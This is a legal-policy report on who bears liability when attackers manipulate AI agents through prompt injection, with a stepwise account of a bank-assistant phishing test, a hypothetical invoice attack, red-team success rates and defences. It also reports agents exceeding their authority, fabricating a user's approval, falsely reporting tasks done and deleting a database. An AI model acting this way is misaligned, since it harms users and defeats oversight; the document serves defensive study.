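# Who bears liability when a third party manipulates a deployed AI agent

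## How an AI agent is manipulated and who might pay

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as email, browsers, databases or payment systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort mail and buy supplies. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text that changes what the agent does next. The agent may then leak data, pay the wrong person or damage a system.

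The attacker should bear that loss but seldom pays, so the law must leave it with someone else: the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it, the person who gave it the task, or the victim. In the United States, who bears the loss depends mostly on tort law (the rules on civil wrongs outside contract), which varies by state.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

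*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that runs on a language model and can plan and take actions toward a goal over many rounds. In a typical round, the software sends the model a body of text containing the builder's standing instructions, the user's task, a list of tools and whatever the agent has read so far. The model produces more text, which may name a tool and its inputs, such as an address and the wording of an email. Ordinary program code then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. An agent can therefore act without a person first reviewing the model's text, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text and a person decides whether to act on it.

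The weakness is that the builder's instructions and the outside material both reach the model as strings of natural language, so the model can't tell them apart by data type, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* points out. David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the underlying mechanism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, and nothing in that procedure marks some of the text as commands and the rest as material to work on.

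SQL injection, the attack in David C's title, is nearly 30 years old. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers cure this by passing the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never executes the entry, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for outside text. Developers can train it to give some instructions priority, or put markers around outside text, and these measures make a successful attack less likely. But David C judges that prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

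Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no authority to instruct it. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of telling a chatbot that it is now in debug mode and should reveal its hidden rules. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text where the agent will come across it. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. Criminals have also tried this for money. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

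The indirect form is harder for liability law. Someone who types into a chat box is a user, has usually accepted the operator's terms, and can lose their account. Whoever hides a line in a web page has no relationship with anyone involved, and the user who set the task has done nothing wrong.

David C recommends that engineers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that holds powers an attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf. The agent's tools therefore limit the harm an attacker can cause. An agent that can only summarise email can mislead its reader, but the same model connected to a payment system can send away the reader's money. Blame is hard to place partly because the company that connects the model to such tools is often not the company that trained it.

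### The two-cent transfer

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), published in April 2026 by the security company Blue41, gives an unusually clear demonstration of how an AI agent can be manipulated. It describes a test on an assistant at bunq, a European online bank with more than 20 million customers. It does not name the assistant, but the bank's public one, Finn, lets customers ask about their spending in conversation instead of searching the app (FStech, *bunq upgrades genAI assistant to boost user experience*).

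The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends the target €0.02 and writes a carefully worded text into the description field, where people normally put "rent" or "dinner". The attacker's work ends there.
2. The customer opens the banking app and asks the assistant something routine, such as a list of recent transactions.
3. The assistant fetches the records, the €0.02 transfer among them, and passes them to the language model together with the question.
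4. The model treats the description as an instruction, and the assistant's answer turns into a request to confirm the customer's identity again, apparently from the bank.

That answer is phishing, a message disguised as coming from a trusted sender to obtain credentials or money. It appears inside the bank's own app and can cite the customer's real transactions, so it is far more convincing than an unsolicited email. The attacker needed neither malware nor access to the customer's phone.

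The bank's filters caught a crude version of the text with high confidence but missed the careful one, because by itself it read like an ordinary transaction description. It became dangerous only when the assistant passed it to the model. Blue41 and bunq then discussed fixes, such as withholding unneeded transaction fields from the model and restricting links in its answers, and together confirmed that the measures bunq adopted had fixed the vulnerability.

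This account comes from Blue41, which ran the test and sells software for monitoring agents while they run. A second version of the case study, without the bank's name, ends by promoting that software and offering to assess the reader's systems. The finding that filters are not enough is also Blue41's argument for buying the software. No one lost money, because the attack Vissers and Van hamme describe was a controlled demonstration with no real victim. The claims about how the filters performed and how well the repair works rest on their word, but the mechanism does not, because David C explains it on general grounds.

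### Manipulation, misuse and misbehaviour

An outsider manipulates a deployed agent by causing it to act against the interests of those it serves, or of others. A user who tells an agent to send out fake invoices is instead misusing it. In that case the agent does what its user asked, and the wrongdoer is a customer whom the provider may be able to identify.

Agents also do harm when no third party has manipulated them, as in the central case of *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Alice asks her agent to book a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The document with her personal details is stored with a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance. She has told the agent to check with her before any high-impact step, but she is asleep, and the agent hacks the provider's servers to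 get the document. The hack disrupts the service and exposes other people's files, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. The paper also cites a real incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database.

These accidents can look alike to the victim, but they raise different legal problems. The main difficulty with Alice's agent is whether anyone could have foreseen such behaviour. When an agent is manipulated, someone intended the harm, so the question is whether a company is liable for another person's crime.

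In practice, it is not always easy to tell a manipulated agent from a faulty one. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. They also reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, which can happen without any outsider. After a real loss, the planted text may be the only evidence that the agent was manipulated rather than faulty, so who pays could depend heavily on whether anyone kept a record of what the agent had read.

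### An invented case: the $40,000 invoice

Suppose a distributor buys a purchasing agent from an agent builder, which runs it on another company's model. The agent reads email from suppliers, checks their invoices and can pay up to $50,000 at a time without anyone's approval. It also has access to the distributor's customer records.

An attacker sends an invoice that looks ordinary to a human reader but contains hidden text. The agent processes the hidden text, pays $40,000 into the attacker's account, and emails out the records of 2,000 customers. Fraudsters then use the records to take $500 from each customer, or $1,000,000 in all. The total loss is $1,040,000, and about 96 percent of it falls on the customers, who had no say in what the agent could do.

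Invoice fraud by email is common, but hiding instructions for AI agents in the emails is newer. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, reported on a campaign of more than a million emails in which the senders posed as company executives and told accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. In October 2026, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, reported an invoice fraud that targeted both people and email agents, with hidden instructions for the agents. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the invoices were for about $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers, and the hidden text told any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message to what looked like an accounts-payable address.

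Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent mentions no agent that carried out the instruction. The invented case therefore goes further than this campaign, because the attack succeeds and the agent pays the invoice instead of passing it along.

The $50,000 limit does not help the distributor, because the attacker asks for less. Even if the attacker asked for more, a limit that exists only as an instruction to the model might not help. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

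There are two claimants. The distributor has lost $40,000 of its own money and has a contract with the agent builder. The customers have lost $1,000,000, have dealt only with the distributor, and probably could not name the builder or the model developer.

### What each party controls

To judge who should have prevented the loss, it helps to know first who was able to. IMDA's paper approaches carelessness the same way, starting with what each party controls. It records discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, who took part without committing their employers. The table follows the paper's list of roles and adds the invented case in the last column. IMDA calls the agent builder a "system provider".

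| Party | Within its control | Outside its control | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits on output, stated uses | How others adapt, instruct and use the model | Trained the model that treated the hidden text as an instruction |
| Tool provider | How a tool works, who may call it, how often | When an agent calls the tool, and for what | Supplied the email and payment connections |
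| Agent builder | Standing instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, access controls, approval features | How far the deployer relies on the agent; the quality of the deployer's data | Put supplier email and payments into one agent |
| Deployer | Permissions, the data within reach, human oversight, choice of task | Flaws in the design of a bought-in agent; outages of outside tools | Allowed payments up to $50,000 and opened the customer records |
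| User | The task, the context, monitoring, approvals at set points | Flaws in the agent's design | The employee who told the agent to process invoices |
| Outside victim | Very little | The entire chain | The 2,000 customers |

IMDA's longer list adds the platforms on which builders assemble agents, and the companies that supply or run the software coordinating an agent's steps. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give a simpler list of model providers, agent providers and the "principal" who delegates a task. They note that agent providers mostly take their models from outside or adapt open-source ones. If something goes wrong, a model's developer can cut off a customer it serves over the internet, but not one who has downloaded the model.

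One party may hold several roles. A distributor that wrote its own agent would be both builder and deployer, with only the model developer and the tool providers above it. At bunq, the bank was the deployer, and the customer was both the user and the intended victim.

Different precautions would have prevented different parts of the hypothetical loss, which will matter when a court divides the damages. If the distributor had kept its customer records out of the purchasing agent's reach, the loss would have been only the $40,000. If the builder had required a person to approve any payment to a new account, the $40,000 would probably not have been sent, but the records would still have been disclosed. A model that ignored the hidden text would have prevented both losses, but this is the only one of the three precautions that nobody can guarantee.

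### What a claimant has to prove

The agent cannot be a defendant, because software is not a legal person. The attacker can be, and the case would be easy on the merits, but finding the attacker is difficult. Sublime Security, an email-security company, has described financial fraud run through an anonymous email service that requires no password. In another invoice scam, IRONSCALES, also an email-security company, found that the attacker had registered a web domain through a privacy-protecting registrar only days before sending the message. A bank transfer like the one in the bunq test is easier to trace, though the account may belong to somebody else. Even a claimant who identifies the attacker may find that the attacker lives abroad, has moved the money, or never had anything close to $1,040,000. Because lawsuits cost money from the start, a sensible claimant looks for a defendant with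 assets or insurance.

Against such a defendant the main route is negligence, the tort of causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. Its elements, which IMDA describes as broadly the same across common-law countries, are:

- Duty: the defendant owed this claimant reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the law requires.
- Causation: the breach brought about the loss, and the loss is not too remote from it.
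- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates, and can prove how much.

A person harmed by an AI agent may have claims other than negligence. Gabison and Xian explain that under US product liability law, a person harmed by a defective product can sue anyone in the supply chain, sometimes without having to show carelessness. A business that delegates work to an AI agent may also be liable for choosing or supervising it badly, if courts extend to software the rules they apply to human agents.

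The distributor can first try a claim under its contract with the builder, unless the builder has disclaimed liability for the loss. The customers can't, because a contract ordinarily binds and protects only its parties, a doctrine called privity, so they can't directly rely on the builder's promises to the distributor. Their most direct claim is against the distributor, which held their records and gave the agent access to them. The distributor is therefore a claimant for $40,000 and a likely defendant for $1,000,000. To win a negligence claim against the builder or the model developer, the customers must persuade a court that a software company owes a duty of care to people it has never dealt with.

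Each of these defendants will blame the criminal. That argument bears on duty, because the law does not generally require one person to protect another from crime, and on causation, because the attacker's act may displace the company's carelessness as the legal cause of the harm. Breach is a more technical question that depends on what a builder or deployer could have done about hidden text in an invoice, what it would have cost, and how often it would have worked.

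## Safeguards against manipulation and how well they work

The companies behind an agent can try to stop hidden text in an invoice from manipulating it by changing the model or the software around it. A model-level defence is training or filtering meant to make the model ignore planted instructions. It makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule one out. An architectural safeguard is a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as a restricted permission or a required approval, so it holds even when the model follows planted text. The model developer mostly controls training, while the agent builder and the deployer control most architectural safeguards and usually end up with a less useful agent when they add them.

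### Training and filtering

Developers train a model to resist planted instructions by attacking it during training and rewarding it for carrying on with its task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated version of this, in which the company trained one model, GPT-Red, to write attacks and a group of other models to withstand them. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked and a defender when it resisted and still finished its task, so attack and defence improved together. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Sol version fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss in its ordinary abilities.

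If that holds generally, training has little downside for the model's users. It does take the developer a lot of computing power. OpenAI gave GPT-Red about as much as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. But the 0.05 percent covers direct attacks by the same attacker that helped train the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how the hidden text reaches the purchasing agent.

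A filter checks text before the model acts on it, or an action before the software carries it out. The developer, the builder and the deployer can each add one. The simplest filters block known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A filter that is itself a language model handles rewording better. However, *Beyond guardrails*, by the business software company Red Hat, points out that a small filter model may miss a disguised instruction that the larger main model can decode and follow, while a filter as powerful as the main model slows every request and raises costs. Red Hat regards filters as a safety net at best, and the bunq test is consistent with this view.

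### How often attacks still succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models of 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to manipulate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results and stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model failed at least once.

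The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound. But that bound depends on the attacker. When OpenAI ran a copy of the contest against GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 percent.

Anthropic published more recent figures in the September 2026 system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan tested the model on 1,804 attacks that had worked well across many models. The attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent of the time with 15. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most other companies' models had rates between 24 and 53 percent. Fable 5.1 did best in tool use, the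 setting closest to the purchasing agent, where the rate after 15 attempts rounded to zero.

Those attacks were a fixed collection. As Dziemian and colleagues note, defences that stopped every attack in a fixed test have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Anthropic therefore also used attackers that had practised on the test scenarios or had refined their attacks on earlier models. Its results for Fable 5.1 were:

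| Setting | Attempts that succeeded, without extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

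In the first three rows, the extra safeguard is a filter on incoming text, and the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. In the browsing row, there is also a filter on the agent's actions, and the attacker had only 10 attempts. The zero in that row is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacks came from tests against an older model and nobody adapted them to the new safeguards. Against the stronger coding attacker, the filter blocked about three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers can't practise on the exact target and repeated attempts may give them away.

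In the coding tests, a separate safety classifier, meant to stop misuse for hacking, passed many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from requests the older model answered, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be far more robust than 57 percent suggests, although the requests it answered may also have been easier to resist. Customers get the two models together, so in this case the safeguard against hacking misuse weakened the safeguard against manipulation.

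A single attack success rate for a model means little without details of the setting and the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of a February 2026 Anthropic system card, withstood all 200 manipulation attempts in one coding test. When the model operated a computer screen, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1 percent even with safeguards.

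Even a very low success rate leads to some losses when attackers send text in bulk. In Gray Swan's fixed test, five of 7,124 runs with Fable 5.1 ended in a successful attack, or 0.07 percent. If an attacker sent equally effective text to 1,000 separate agents, and each independently had that chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least one would be about 50 percent (1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1,000). The invoice campaign that Microsoft observed ran to more than a million emails, though those were aimed at people. On a given day, at least one of a robust model's many users will probably suffer a loss, even though any one company is unlikely to.

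### What official bodies expect

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete cure, and calls it a residual risk that no product can remove. He advises buyers to be wary of any seller who claims a product can "stop" the attack. He says designers should assume that whoever plants the injected text can use the agent's tools directly, and ask what the worst result would be. If a business can't accept the risk that remains after precautions, he adds, a language model may be the wrong tool.

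CAISI makes a weaker claim, calling these attacks an ongoing challenge for the secure use of agents. OpenAI agrees with the British view. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser with a built-in agent, it compares prompt injection to scams on people and says the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". This admission is more credible because a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to say the opposite. However, it may also help such a company defend itself if a claimant later argues that it should have prevented an attack.

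The harm may still be avoidable. David C recommends using ordinary program code to limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. The deployer usually decides what to allow, provided the builder lets it switch off each tool and data source. The hypothetical purchasing agent needs the distributor's supplier list and open orders. It doesn't need the customer records, so the distributor could remove them with almost no loss, unless it also wanted the agent to arrange deliveries to customers. Users can also limit an agent's access. OpenAI advises people to use its browser agent without logging in to their accounts where possible, and to give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to read their email and do whatever is needed.

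But a purchasing agent does need to pay. To address this, David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion on the social network X. While a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A supplier may submit an invoice to the distributor but can't order the distributor's bank to pay it, so an agent reading the invoice couldn't do so either. The rule would stop both halves of the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying legitimate invoices by itself, which is the job the distributor bought it to do. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the person who proposed the rule conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

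A less drastic rule is to limit what an agent can access in a single session. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs it to read planted text, hold private data and have a way to send that data out. A builder can make sure that no session has all three, for example by closing the connection to the customer records before the agent opens a supplier's email. This greatly restricts an agent that answers strangers' emails from private files, but has little effect on one that buys supplies. The builder also has to account for every way data could leave. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that blocks most outside connections but still permits email, so planted text can make the agent send the data in a plausible message. The rule wouldn't have saved the $40,000, because it is aimed at leaks and a wrong payment requires no private data.

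### Separating the reader from the planner

A builder can also divide the work between two models, so that the one that reads strangers' text never decides what to do. The best-known design of this sort is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls it a strong defence, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the layer of rules that goes with it. Applied to invoices, the design would work like this:

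1. A planning model sees the employee's request, "pay this week's invoices", but never sees an invoice. It writes the steps as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. A second model reads the invoices and returns the values that the program asks for, such as a supplier's name and an amount. It has no tools and can't change the steps.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
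4. Before each payment or email, that software checks the values against fixed rules. One rule might forbid paying an account number that came from an email.

The planning model never receives the hidden text, so it can't follow it. The reading model may follow it but can't act. This protection doesn't depend on how cleverly the text is worded. The builder doesn't need access to either model's internals, so a company that rents its model from a developer can still install the design. A deployer that has bought a finished agent usually can't, although it may be able to set some of the rules.

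*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes two kinds of attack, and separating the models stops only the first. An attack on the control flow makes the agent do a different task, such as emailing out customer records when it should be paying invoices. An attack on the data flow leaves the task unchanged but supplies false content for it, such as the wrong account number. Only the rules in step 4 can stop this second kind, and they work only as well as they are written. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to be sure in advance where a program's data can go.

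The design also makes the agent less flexible. The planning model has to choose the steps before anyone has read the documents, so the design suits routine jobs. Suppose a supplier writes, "Please set last month's overpayment against this bill and send the rest to our new warehouse." A person could do that, but an agent of this design would need a step prepared for such requests or would have to pass the email to an employee. The agent is therefore less useful where work often departs from routine, and accounts departments differ a good deal in this.

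### Approvals, spending limits and records

Many agents ask a person for approval before they take an important action. OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI tells users to check these requests carefully. The builder has to provide the feature, the deployer decides when it applies, and the user has to pay attention. An employee who approves 200 honest invoices a day may well click through a fraudulent one. Even close attention may not be enough if the employee sees only the agent's account of what it is about to do. Dziemian and colleagues give an example in which planted instructions lead an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and then give its user a normal-looking summary of the inbox. An approval screen should therefore take the payee and the amount directly from the payment software.

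The user's approval must also reach the check without passing through the model. In one case that Anthropic found while monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it by quoting an approval the user had never written. No outsider had manipulated it, and Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. Still, a check that relies on the model to report a person's consent depends on the model's judgment, so it is not an architectural safeguard.

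A spending limit works better when the bank or the payment software enforces it. It caps the loss without preventing it, and an attacker can send several invoices below the cap, so the distributor would need a daily limit as well as its $50,000 limit on single payments. A lower limit reduces losses but interrupts staff more often. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-Red manipulated a working agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office into cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. That was the fixed minimum price, which was too low to protect much of the item's value.

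Payment limits also do not stop an agent from promising to pay. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Nobody had manipulated the agent and no money had left his account, but the organisers wanted to be paid.

Delays can make some of an agent's actions reversible. A bank can hold a first payment to a new account for a day, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. The payment hold annoys honest suppliers, and both measures work only if someone notices the problem before the time runs out. The distributor can't reverse a leak of the customer records, because it has no way to take the information back from a criminal.

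Logs record what the agent read and did. David C suggests keeping the model's full input and output along with its tool use, partly because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may show up before one succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues point out that people can't easily find an attack by reading such records, which are long and complicated. Logs are more useful after a loss, and Yao proposes that courts treat them as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its authorised task. A full log also contains a lot of private data, which the deployer has to protect.

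### Who can install each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who can install it | What it costs in usefulness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | Little, according to OpenAI | A failure rate that depends on the attacker |
| Filters | Developer, builder or deployer | Slower and dearer requests, some false alarms | Planted text that looks ordinary |
| Least privilege | Deployer, if the builder provides the settings | Tasks that need the missing access | Harm through the access that remains |
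| Keeping planted text, private data and outward messages apart | Builder, and deployer when it connects data | Replies to strangers that draw on private files | Wrong payments and deletions |
| Separate reading and planning models | Builder | Tasks that change with what a document says | False values, such as a wrong amount |
| Tracking where data came from | Builder, with some rules from the deployer | Unusual cases go to a person | Anything the rules wrongly allow |
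| Human approval | Builder and deployer, with the user's attention | Staff time | Inattentive or misled approvers |
| Spending limits | Deployer, bank or payment provider | Large purchases wait | Losses below the limit, and promises |
| Reversible actions | Builder, tool provider or bank | Delay | Disclosed data, and errors nobody notices in time |
| Logs | Builder and deployer | Storage, and more private data to protect | The attack itself |

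The outside victim cannot install any of these safeguards. The model developer appears in only two rows, but it has more to do if it also builds the agent, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do.

### The $40,000 invoice under two designs

Suppose first that the builder relies on a filter. The software scans each invoice, then a single model reads it, decides what to do and can use every tool. This agent is cheap to build and can handle unusual requests. But if the filter misses hidden text and the model obeys it, no other safeguard prevents the full loss of $1,040,000. As a hypothetical example, if the filter cuts a malicious invoice's chance of success from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, the expected loss per malicious invoice falls from $10,400 to $2,600. A successful attack still causes the full loss, and the attacker can send another invoice next week.

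In the other design, text from an invoice cannot change the payee. The distributor keeps a register of suppliers and their bank accounts, which only its accounts staff can edit. A model without tools reads the invoice and returns a supplier number, an order number and an amount. The payment software looks up the account in the register and compares the amount with the original order. If the supplier isn't in the register or the amounts differ, the software sends the invoice to a person.

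The hidden text may still fool the model that reads it into returning the wrong amount, which the comparison with the order would catch, or the number of another genuine supplier. At worst the distributor would pay a company it knows and could ask for the money back. A dishonest supplier could still bill for goods it never sent, or a fraudster could telephone the accounts staff and talk them into changing a bank account, but businesses faced both frauds long before they had AI agents.

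This rule takes some staff time for every new supplier and every changed account. By itself it protects only the distributor's $40,000, so the design also needs a rule for data. The builder could prevent the agent from sending customer data outside the company, or the distributor could give it no access to those records, and neither step would require the model developer's help.

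## When a company must guard against someone else's crime

American courts start from the position that nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. To hold the distributor or the builder liable, the customers must first persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care. It isn't enough that the distributor could have kept its customer records away from the purchasing agent at almost no cost, or that the builder could have stopped an invoice from changing the payee.

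According to Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* (1992), defendants typically argue both that they had no duty to guard against the crime and that the criminal's act cut off their responsibility for the harm. If a court accepts that the company had no duty, the company doesn't need the second argument.

### The no-duty rule

The usual reference for the rule is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes it, and courts often follow it but don't have to. Under section 314 of the Second Restatement (1965), knowing that another person needs protection does not by itself oblige anyone to provide it. Section 37 of the Third Restatement keeps that rule for people whose conduct has not created a risk of physical harm. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits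 of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement*, by the defence lawyers Schwartz and Appel (2011), argues that other parts of the new text expand liability too far, but accepts section 37 as the traditional rule.

In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970), Judge Wilkey listed several reasons for the rule: crimes are hard to foresee, the standard of protection would be vague, precautions cost money, and protecting citizens is the government's job. The New Hampshire Supreme Court gave another in *Walls v. Oxford Management* (1993), which appears in CALI's casebook chapter *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*. It reasoned that crime is so unlikely on any ordinary occasion that constant precautions would almost always cost more than they save. This reason is weaker for an agent that reads strangers' email all day, because an attacker can send the same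 invoice to thousands of companies at almost no cost.

### Relationships that create a duty

Section 315 of the Second Restatement makes an exception where the defendant has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. A relationship with the wrongdoer matters because it may give the defendant some power to control that person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists could owe a duty of care to a woman their patient had said he would kill, although she was not their patient. In *Volpe v. Gallagher*, Justice Flanders reinstated a verdict against a Rhode Island woman whose mentally ill son kept guns in her house and shot a neighbour. The son had no record of violence, but she could have made him get rid of the guns. Neither case helps the distributor's customers much, because no company in the chain has any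 power over an anonymous sender of invoices.

Their relationship with the distributor gives them a better argument. Section 40 of the Third Restatement lists the relationships that create a duty to protect, including those between carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, landlords and tenants, and businesses and the people on their premises. Courts may add to the list.

*Kline* is the best-known example of a court requiring a company to guard against someone else's crime. Sarah Kline lived in a 585-unit apartment building in Washington, D.C. In 1959, when she moved in, a doorman watched the main entrance day and night. By 1966 the landlord was leaving the entrances largely unguarded, although robberies and assaults in the hallways were increasing. That year an intruder attacked and robbed her outside her door. Judge Wilkey held that the landlord owed her reasonable protection because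 it knew of the earlier crimes and only it could guard the common areas. In his view, the relationships in which courts recognise a duty to protect all involve one person who depends on another's control and so can't fully protect themselves.

That reasoning fits the distributor's customers fairly well, since they cannot restrict who or what can open their records. But they were not on its premises, and a court would have to recognise a new relationship between a business and the people whose data it holds, which is also disputed in data-breach cases. *The Politics of Torts* (Zacharias, 1986) reports that *Kline* itself met fierce criticism and that some judges rejected it outright. In *Walls*, the New Hampshire court refused to base a duty on the landlord-tenant relationship alone.

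The builder and the model developer have no relationship with the customers at all, so a claim against them depends on what they did.

### Acts that create the risk

Anyone who acts must use reasonable care to protect others from the unreasonable risks the act creates. This general principle comes from a comment to section 302 of the Second Restatement of Torts, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020). Section 302B applies the principle to crime, so conduct can be negligent because it exposes someone to a third person's deliberate wrongdoing. Similarly, under section 19 of the Third Restatement, conduct can lack reasonable care because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct.

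These sections describe careless conduct and don't directly settle who owes a duty, so defendants have argued that a duty still requires a special relationship. The Washington Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Robb v. City of Seattle* (2013). It held that a defendant's own act can create the duty if it exposes someone to a recognisably high risk of crime.

Washington's cases also show that a duty can depend on what counts as an act. In *Parrilla v. King County* (2007), a bus driver got off and left the engine running with an erratic passenger aboard. The passenger drove away and injured people, and Judge Dwyer held that the county could owe them a duty. In *Robb*, police officers stopped a man and left shotgun shells lying nearby, and he later shot Michael Robb. The city owed no duty because the officers "did not affirmatively create a new risk", as Courthouse News quotes the chief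 justice. In *Washburn v. City of Federal Way* (2013), an officer served a court order on a man at the home of the woman who had obtained it, then left, and the man killed her. The court found a duty because the officer's conduct had created a new and recognisably high risk, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage.

The builder will compare itself to the officers in *Robb*, arguing that it merely failed to catch an invoice written by a criminal. The customers will compare the agent to the bus, because the builder put a payment system within reach of anyone who could send an email, and the distributor then connected their records. The customers have the better argument about tools and permissions, because the danger did not exist until the companies connected them. *Walls* also supports the customers, since the court held that a landlord may owe a duty when it is responsible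 for a known defect, such as a broken lock, that foreseeably raises the risk of crime.

The case against the model developer is weaker. The developer supplied a model that strangers can fool, but the model can't make payments without tools, and the developer chose neither the tools nor the payment limit. A court might well find the case stronger if the developer had advertised the model for unattended payments.

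All the potential defendants can also argue that the customers lost money but suffered no physical harm. The Third Restatement provisions discussed here concern physical harm, and many states apply an economic loss rule that often bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. The customers' claims could therefore fail even if they prove that the crime was foreseeable.

### Four tests of foreseeability

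Even where an exception applies, a company must guard only against crime it could reasonably foresee. Courts have worked out what counts as foreseeable mainly in cases about attacks in shops, car parks and apartment buildings. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1999), Justice Marcus identifies four tests in their decisions.

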